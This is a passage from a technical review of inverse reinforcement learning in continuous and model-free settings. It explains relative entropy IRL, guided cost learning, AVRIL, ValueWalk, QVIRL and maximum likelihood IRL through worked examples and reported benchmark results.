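Repeated planning is still the main computational obstacle in route choice. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of research up to August 2026, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) note that each destination requires solving a separate planning problem. They suggest compressing the network, using warm starts and learning approximate values that several destinations can share. They also find little evidence on how well learned rewards predict responses to real changes, such as tolls and road closures, or carry over to other networks. The Google Maps study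 tested its rewards on later trips through the same road network, so it does not show how well they predict responses to tolls or closures. Accuracy fell when the researchers applied one region's reward in another.

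## Continuous states and unknown dynamics

A program can list all of the about 200 million segments in the Google Maps road network and look up where each turn leads. It can't list every state of a robot arm or a spacecraft, because position and speed vary continuously. The transition probabilities of these systems are often unknown too.

Dividing each variable into bins makes the number of states finite, but that number grows exponentially with the number of variables. A spacecraft moving in a plane has two variables for position, two for velocity, and one each for angle and rate of rotation. With 20 bins for each of these six variables, there are 20⁶, or 64 million, states. If there are four actions, a single table of action values fills about 2 gigabytes. Halving the width of the bins multiplies the number of states by 64, to 4.1 billion. An arm with seven joints has 14 variables, an angle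 and a speed for each joint, so 20 bins per variable would give 1.6 × 10¹⁸ states.

### What breaks without a list of states

PolicyWalk changes the reward of one state at a time, so it needs a finite vector of rewards, which a continuous state space does not have. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that Ramachandran and Amir's bound on the length of the walk does not hold for infinitely many states. The learner therefore has to describe the reward with a limited number of parameters, such as feature weights, or put a prior on whole functions, as Levine and colleagues did with Gaussian processes.

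The learner also has to approximate Q*, usually with a neural network, and any errors enter the likelihood through an exponential. An error of e in the difference between two action values multiplies the odds between those actions by exp(βe). With β = 5, an error of 0.5 multiplies them by about 12. Only errors that are the same for every action in a state cancel.

If no action value is wrong by more than ε, the log probability of one choice is wrong by at most 2βε. With β = 1 and ε = 0.1, the log-likelihood of 100 demonstrations can be wrong by 20, which changes the likelihood by a factor of almost 500 million. The errors would largely cancel if they were independent, but a network tends to make similar errors in neighbouring states, such as those along an expert's trajectory.

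If the actions are continuous too, the Boltzmann formula gives a probability density, and its denominator becomes an integral:

p(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / ∫ exp(βQ(s,b)) db.

Suppose a steering action lies between −1 and 1 and has value −50(a − a*)², where a* is the best action. With β = 1, the expert's actions are normally distributed around a* with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the normalizing integral is about 0.25. Approximating it with five equally spaced actions gives 0.50 if a* is 0 and 0.04 if a* is 0.25. Using 21 actions makes the approximation accurate, but controlling seven joints with the same spacing requires 21⁷, or about 1.8 billion, action combinations in every state.

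### Whether integrals are enough

Ratia and colleagues write that many algorithms designed for discrete spaces also work in continuous ones if integrals replace the sums and a planner exists. Their experiments use grids and a discrete sailing problem, so they do not test this claim.

The claim is correct in some cases. Suppose a boat is s metres off course, a correction a moves it to s + a, and the reward is −θs² − a². With γ = 0.9 and θ = 0.61, the Bellman equation gives an optimal correction of −0.5s. Q* is quadratic in a, so the Boltzmann density is a normal distribution around −0.5s with variance 1/(4β). The learner can calculate the likelihood exactly and recover θ from the size of the expert's corrections. Neu and Szepesvári's bound on how fast Q* changes with the weights also still holds, because it does not depend on the number of states.

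Most continuous problems have no such solution, and most of the difficulty is then in meeting the condition about the planner. Computing the likelihood requires accurate values for actions the expert did not take, and computing the gradient requires the derivative of those values with respect to every weight, so a planner that returns only one good trajectory is not enough. The fast method of computing the derivatives, inverting I − γP^π, is unavailable because this is not a finite matrix when states are continuous.

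Policy matching fails under a literal replacement if the actions are continuous. The expert almost never repeats a state or an action exactly, so its observed policy in a visited state is an infinitely narrow spike at the recorded action. The integral of the squared error is then infinite for all weights. Expanding the square shows that the infinite part does not depend on θ. Dropping it leaves a usable loss,

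∫ π_θ(b|s)² db − 2π_θ(a|s),

but this is a change to the method and not just a change of notation. Maximum likelihood needs no such repair. For PolicyWalk, an integral can replace the sum over next states, but nothing similar replaces the list of rewards.

### Why the transition probabilities matter

When the learner compares two rewards, the transition probabilities in a trajectory's likelihood cancel, except those inside the action values, which all three methods use. Suppose the road to the right at the fork is sometimes blocked, so an expert who chooses it reaches the second state with probability q and otherwise gets nothing. Going right is then worth 0.9qθ₂, and the learner can infer only the product qθ₂ from the expert's choices. If θ₁ = 0 and the expert chooses right eight times out of ten, θ₂ is 1.54 if q = 1 and 3.08 if q = 0.5.

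Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list Bayesian IRL and policy matching among the methods that assume a known or accurately learned model. They concede that most such methods need only a subroutine that finds an optimal policy, which could be trial-and-error reinforcement learning. But an IRL method has to run this subroutine for every reward it considers, and each run would need a large number of trials.

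### Reweighting sampled trajectories

Relative entropy IRL removes the need for transition probabilities by working with whole trajectories. It starts from a baseline policy, such as choosing actions uniformly at random, and looks for the distribution over trajectories that is closest to the baseline's while roughly matching the expert's feature counts. The solution has the form

P(τ) ∝ D(τ) U(τ) exp(θ·f_τ),

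where f_τ is the discounted sum of the features along trajectory τ, D(τ) is the probability of its transitions and U(τ) is the probability of its actions under the baseline.

The learner cannot compute D(τ), but it can run a policy in the real environment, which then produces transitions with the right frequencies. The algorithm is:

1. Average the feature sums f_τ over the expert's trajectories.
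2. Run any known policy π in the environment and record N trajectories.
3. Give each recorded trajectory the weight U(τ)/π(τ) × exp(θ·f_τ), where π(τ) is the probability of its actions under π.
4. Move θ towards the expert's average and away from the weighted average of the samples, with a small pull towards zero.
5. Return to step 3 with the same samples.

Up to a constant, the weight in step 3 is the desired probability of the trajectory divided by the probability of sampling it. Both probabilities contain D(τ), which cancels. The pull towards zero comes from the tolerance in matching the expert's features and acts like the Laplace prior in Bayesian IRL.

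Suppose the learner tries the fork ten times at random and happens to go left six times and right four. The weighted share of right turns is 4e^d/(6 + 4e^d), where d = 0.9θ₂ − θ₁. Without the tolerance, this share matches the expert's 80% when d = ln 6, or 1.79, instead of the correct 1.39. More samples would reduce the error.

The method keeps the exponential of the reward but applies it to trajectories, so the expert no longer makes a separate noisy choice at each step. In random environments it uses the same approximate distribution as Ziebart and colleagues, so it also overstates how attractive gambles are.

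Boularias and colleagues tested relative entropy IRL on a racetrack with 5,100 states and a 50-by-50 grid, with ten demonstrations in each. On the racetrack, maximum entropy IRL with a learned model did equally well, but that model was given the possible next states and only had to estimate the probability of success. On the grid, with an inaccurate learned model, maximum entropy IRL missed the goal's high reward and its policy earned an average reward of zero. Relative entropy IRL learned a reward similar to the true one with only ten random trajectories. In both tests, the researchers used the true transition probabilities to plan for the learned rewards, so the results show that the method can learn a reward without a model, but planning without one wasn't tested.

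The third test was a continuous task, the ball-in-a-cup game, in which the player swings a ball on a string into a cup. The method learned a reward with 290 features from ten recorded human successes and 1,000 sampled trajectories, and this reward led to success in every trial. The policy search started from slightly altered recordings of other human attempts, so the reward only had to guide the search over a short distance.

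The main weakness is that the samples come from one fixed policy. On the racetrack, a policy that chooses uniformly among five actions produces any particular sequence of 40 actions with probability 5⁻⁴⁰, about 10⁻²⁸. Many sequences there are nearly as good as the expert's, but in a harder task random samples may include nothing like good behaviour.

### Sampling where the current reward is high

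Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, improve the sampling policy while they learn the reward. They describe the task by a cost, which is the negative of a reward, and compute it with a neural network. The probability of a trajectory is exp(−c(τ))/Z, and the learner estimates Z by averaging exp(−c(τ))/q(τ) over trajectories drawn from a distribution q. If q(τ) were exactly proportional to exp(−c(τ)), every term in the average would equal Z and one sample would be enough. The method moves q towards this ideal as follows:

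1. Run the current controller on the robot and add the trajectories to the collection.
2. Adjust the cost network to make the demonstrations more probable, using the whole collection to estimate Z.
3. Fit simple linear models of the dynamics around the latest trajectories and use them to improve the controller slightly for the new cost.
4. Return to step 1.

When they trained on small batches, the researchers had to include the demonstrations among the samples. Otherwise the network could keep lowering the cost of the demonstrations with no nearby samples to raise the estimate of Z, and the objective often grew without limit. They also penalised costs that change abruptly over time or do not fall as a demonstration approaches its goal. Many costs fit the demonstrations, and these penalties favour some over others, as a prior would.

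They tested the method on a PR2 robot with 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task. In one task, the robot had to put a plate in a dish rack. A cost the researchers wrote by hand had made it move so aggressively that it cracked a plate. In the other task, it had to pour almonds into a cup that it located by camera. The table gives success rates with neural-network costs. "Reoptimised" means that the robot learned a new controller from the finished cost.

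| Task | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning, controller | Guided cost learning, reoptimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

The methods used similar numbers of samples, so adaptive sampling made a large difference. The last column matters most to a user who wants the reward itself. In the pouring task, the learned cost was reliable only near trajectories the robot had sampled during learning. Finn and colleagues suggest that users can keep the controller and discard the cost, but this gives up the main reason for learning a reward.

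Guided cost learning keeps the same part of the Boltzmann model as relative entropy IRL: the exponential over whole trajectories.

### Learning action values and a reward posterior together

Some users cannot run trials at all. A hospital has records of doctors' decisions but cannot let a half-trained program treat patients. Chan and van der Schaar designed AVRIL (Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning) for this case. It restores the Boltzmann formula for single actions and trains two neural networks on the recordings alone. One gives action values, and the other gives a mean and a variance for the reward at each point. The training objective adds up three terms for each recorded step from (s,a) to (s′,a′):

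- the log probability of the expert's action under the Boltzmann formula
- a penalty for moving the reward distribution away from the prior
- λ times the log probability, under the reward distribution, of the implied reward Q(s,a) − γQ(s′,a′)

The third term connects the networks. If Q(s,a) = 2, Q(s′,a′) = 1 and γ = 0.9, the implied reward is 2 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1. If the reward network gives a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the implied reward is two standard deviations too high, and training brings the networks closer to agreement. The learner never plans, and it uses the recorded next state instead of transition probabilities. Since a′ is the action the expert actually took next, the action values include the expert's future mistakes, as in maximum likelihood IRL.

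AVRIL predicted doctors' decisions about ventilators and antibiotics in intensive care records most accurately of the methods compared. This is indirect evidence about the reward, because a program can predict decisions well by imitating doctors without learning a reward. The learned reward for putting a patient on a ventilator rose as blood oxygen fell below average, which makes medical sense.

The posterior is much less trustworthy. It is overconfident because AVRIL learns only one set of action values and ties the reward to it, although many sets fit the same demonstrations. On a 3-by-3 grid, Bajgar and colleagues found that the posterior gave extremely low probability to the true rewards of both the goal and a dangerous cell. The dangerous cell had a reward of −30, but AVRIL rated it no worse than most other cells because the expert had never entered it. A version of AVRIL with access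 to the transition probabilities corrected this misjudgment, which was therefore due to the lack of a model.

### Sampling action values instead of rewards

ValueWalk, which Bajgar and colleagues published in 2024, keeps the whole of Ramachandran and Amir's expert model, including Q*. It avoids planning by reversing the calculation. For a finite problem, each step works like this:

1. Propose a value Q(s,a) for every state and action.
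2. Calculate the reward that makes these values optimal, r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′).
3. Use the reward to calculate the prior and the action values to calculate the likelihood.
4. Accept or reject the values and the reward together.

Suppose the sampler proposes action values of 0 for left and 1.39 for right at the fork, and 1 for the only action in the second state. The rewards follow directly: 0 for left, 1.39 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.49 for right, and 1 in the second state. The prior also needs a correction factor, a determinant, because equal volumes of action values do not correspond to equal volumes of rewards. The sampler can reuse this factor until the optimal policy changes.

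The calculation is easy to differentiate if a smooth approximation replaces the maximum. ValueWalk therefore samples with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the gradient of the posterior to make long moves that are still likely to be accepted. The table gives the seconds needed per effective sample, a measure that accounts for correlation between successive samples.

| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
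|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, ValueWalk is 320 times as fast as PolicyWalk. Better proposals account for a factor of 13, and sampling action values accounts for a further factor of 24.

For continuous states, the sampler proposes parameters for an action-value function and calculates rewards only at chosen points. A Gaussian process can then extend the rewards to the rest of the space. If the learner has a simulator, it averages over sampled next states. Otherwise it uses the single recorded next state, as AVRIL does.

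That shortcut is exact only if the environment is deterministic. Suppose an action with a true reward of 0 leads to a state worth 10 or 0 with equal probability, and γ = 0.9. The action is worth 4.5, so the inferred reward is −4.5 when the next state is worth 10 and 4.5 when it is worth 0. These rewards average to zero, but a prior that favours small rewards penalises both, and therefore penalises the correct action values. In finite problems, a more principled remedy is to put a prior on the transition probabilities and sample them along with the action values. The likelihood must then include the probabilities of the recorded transitions, because they no longer cancel.

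Bajgar and colleagues compared ValueWalk with AVRIL on three simulated control tasks: balancing a pole, swinging up a double pendulum and landing a spacecraft. Both methods came close to the expert's performance with 15 demonstrated trajectories, but ValueWalk needed fewer. ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours, compared with one to five minutes for AVRIL. For continuous actions, ValueWalk replaces the integral in the Boltzmann formula with a set of sampled actions. This works with one or two action variables, but the researchers leave larger numbers to future work.

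### Alternating policy and reward updates

Maximum likelihood IRL can avoid the integral altogether if it uses the log-sum-exp backup. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, use a Boltzmann policy with this backup and β = 1. As with the maximum entropy distribution, the log-sum-exp values V then cancel along a trajectory except for the first, though here only on average. With later steps discounted, the expected log-likelihood is

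(the expert's expected discounted reward) − V(starting state).

Its gradient for a linear reward is simply the expert's feature expectations minus those of the Boltzmann policy. The learner does not have to differentiate Q or evaluate the normaliser. It only needs trajectories from both policies, and it can get its own by acting in the environment. Each iteration does the following:

1. Evaluate the current policy under the current reward.
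2. Improve the policy once by making it proportional to the exponential of the resulting action values.
3. Take one trajectory from the expert and run the new policy to get another.
4. Change the reward parameters to raise the reward along the expert's trajectory and lower it along the learner's.

The learner never finishes planning for any one reward, so the policy always lags behind the current reward. Each iteration multiplies the lag by γ and adds an amount proportional to the last change in the reward. With γ = 0.99 and steady changes, the lag can build up to 100 times the amount added in one iteration, so the reward has to change slowly.

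Zeng and colleagues prove that, with suitable step sizes, the average squared gradient falls in proportion to 1/√K after K iterations, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many iterations. The likelihood is concave for a linear reward, so the method approaches the best fit, but with a neural-network reward it may reach only a point where the gradient is zero. The proof assumes an exact evaluation in step 1, while the experiments used a few updates of an approximate method.

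The tests used simulated robots with continuous states and actions, and a single expert trajectory for each robot. The table shows the average total reward. GAIL is an adversarial method that learns only a policy, and f-IRL learns a reward by matching the states the expert visits.

| Robot | Direct copying | GAIL | f-IRL | Maximum likelihood, state reward | Maximum likelihood, state-action reward | Expert |
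|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 20 | 2,816 | 3,075 | 3,090 | 3,122 | 3,593 |
| Half-Cheetah | −2 | 3,302 | 4,376 | 4,473 | 4,087 | 5,098 |
| Walker | −14 | 1,113 | 4,464 | 4,380 | 4,505 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 760 | 1,154 | 4,572 | 4,675 | 4,984 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 78 | 3,016 | 5,244 | 5,390 | 5,241 | 5,351 |

Direct copying failed almost completely with so little data. The better of the two maximum likelihood versions beat f-IRL by only 1% to 9%, and this comparison favours maximum likelihood because the better version was chosen after the results were known.

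The researchers also learned a state-only reward from one four-legged robot and used it to train another with disabled legs. The second robot scored 188, compared with 156 when trained with f-IRL's reward and 320 with the true reward. The learned reward was useful in the new environment but achieved less than 60% of the true reward's score.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

QVIRL (Q-based Variational IRL), published by Bajgar and colleagues in 2026, is a major advance in continuous Bayesian IRL. Like ValueWalk, it uses a Boltzmann likelihood based on the optimal action values, Q*, but it trains a neural network instead of running a random walk. For any set of state-action pairs, the network outputs a joint normal distribution over their optimal values, including their correlations. QVIRL uses the Bellman equation to convert this into a distribution over rewards. Unlike AVRIL, it therefore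 represents uncertainty about the action values as well as the reward.

The larger of two normally distributed values is not normally distributed, so QVIRL approximates the maximum in the Bellman equation by a normal distribution with roughly the right mean and variance. It also approximates the average of the Boltzmann formula over uncertain action values. For example, if one action's value is higher by 1 and β = 2, the expert picks that action with probability 0.88. If the difference is uncertain, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the approximation lowers this probability to 0.70.

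Bajgar and colleagues tested the posteriors on 100 random 8-by-8 grids. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 100.

| Method | True reward inside the 90% interval | Score of the policy for the mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 89% of states | 75 |
| QVIRL | 90% of states | 71 |
| AVRIL | 52% of states | −22 |

QVIRL's intervals were about as reliable as ValueWalk's, but it represented the worst cases less accurately. When the researchers planned for the worst tenth of the posterior instead of the mean, the score in those cases rose only from 49.0 to 49.7, while the expected score fell from 106 to 90. This is a serious limitation for users who want the posterior mainly to avoid disasters. Expected scores can exceed 100 because the scale uses the true reward, while the average is over the posterior.

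QVIRL is also the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels. With 20 demonstrations, it scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn, a leading method that gives no posterior. QVIRL predicted held-out expert actions far better, with a log-likelihood of −2.09 in Pong against −12.43 for IQ-Learn. But if these are averages per action, QVIRL was still overconfident, because guessing uniformly among Pong's six actions would score −1.79.

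Progress on maximum likelihood has been mostly theoretical or aimed at learning without trials. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) proves that the objective becomes concave in the reward parameters as a neural-network reward grows infinitely wide. This extends the guarantee of a best fit beyond linear rewards, though only approximately for networks of practical size. *BiCQL-ML* (Park, 2025) learns from recordings alone. It alternates between fitting action values, which it keeps low for actions missing from the data, and changing the reward to favour the expert's actions. It does not train a separate policy, and it outperformed three imitation-learning methods on simulated robots.

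### What remains costly

Continuous actions are still the main obstacle for Bayesian methods. QVIRL's likelihood sums over a list of actions, and ValueWalk approximates the integral over actions by sampling, which takes too many points when there are many action variables. Maximum likelihood can handle robots with many joints more easily because the gradient that Zeng and colleagues use requires only trajectories, while a posterior requires the likelihood itself.

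However, maximum likelihood needs a lot of interaction with the environment, which Zeng and colleagues identify as the limitation of their method. A later version learns from recordings by fitting a transition model and penalising behaviour that the data do not support. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), that version's guarantee relies on a linear model of the environment and does not extend directly to neural networks.

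Learning from recordings alone also leaves the reward uncertain wherever the expert did not go. QVIRL can reduce some of this uncertainty by using trajectories from the apprentice or any other policy, since the Bellman equation holds for every action, not just the expert's. Bajgar and colleagues recommend adding such data whenever possible. In continuous problems, the user then has to choose how much weight to give the prior relative to the demonstrations, whereas Bayes' rule sets this automatically in finite problems.
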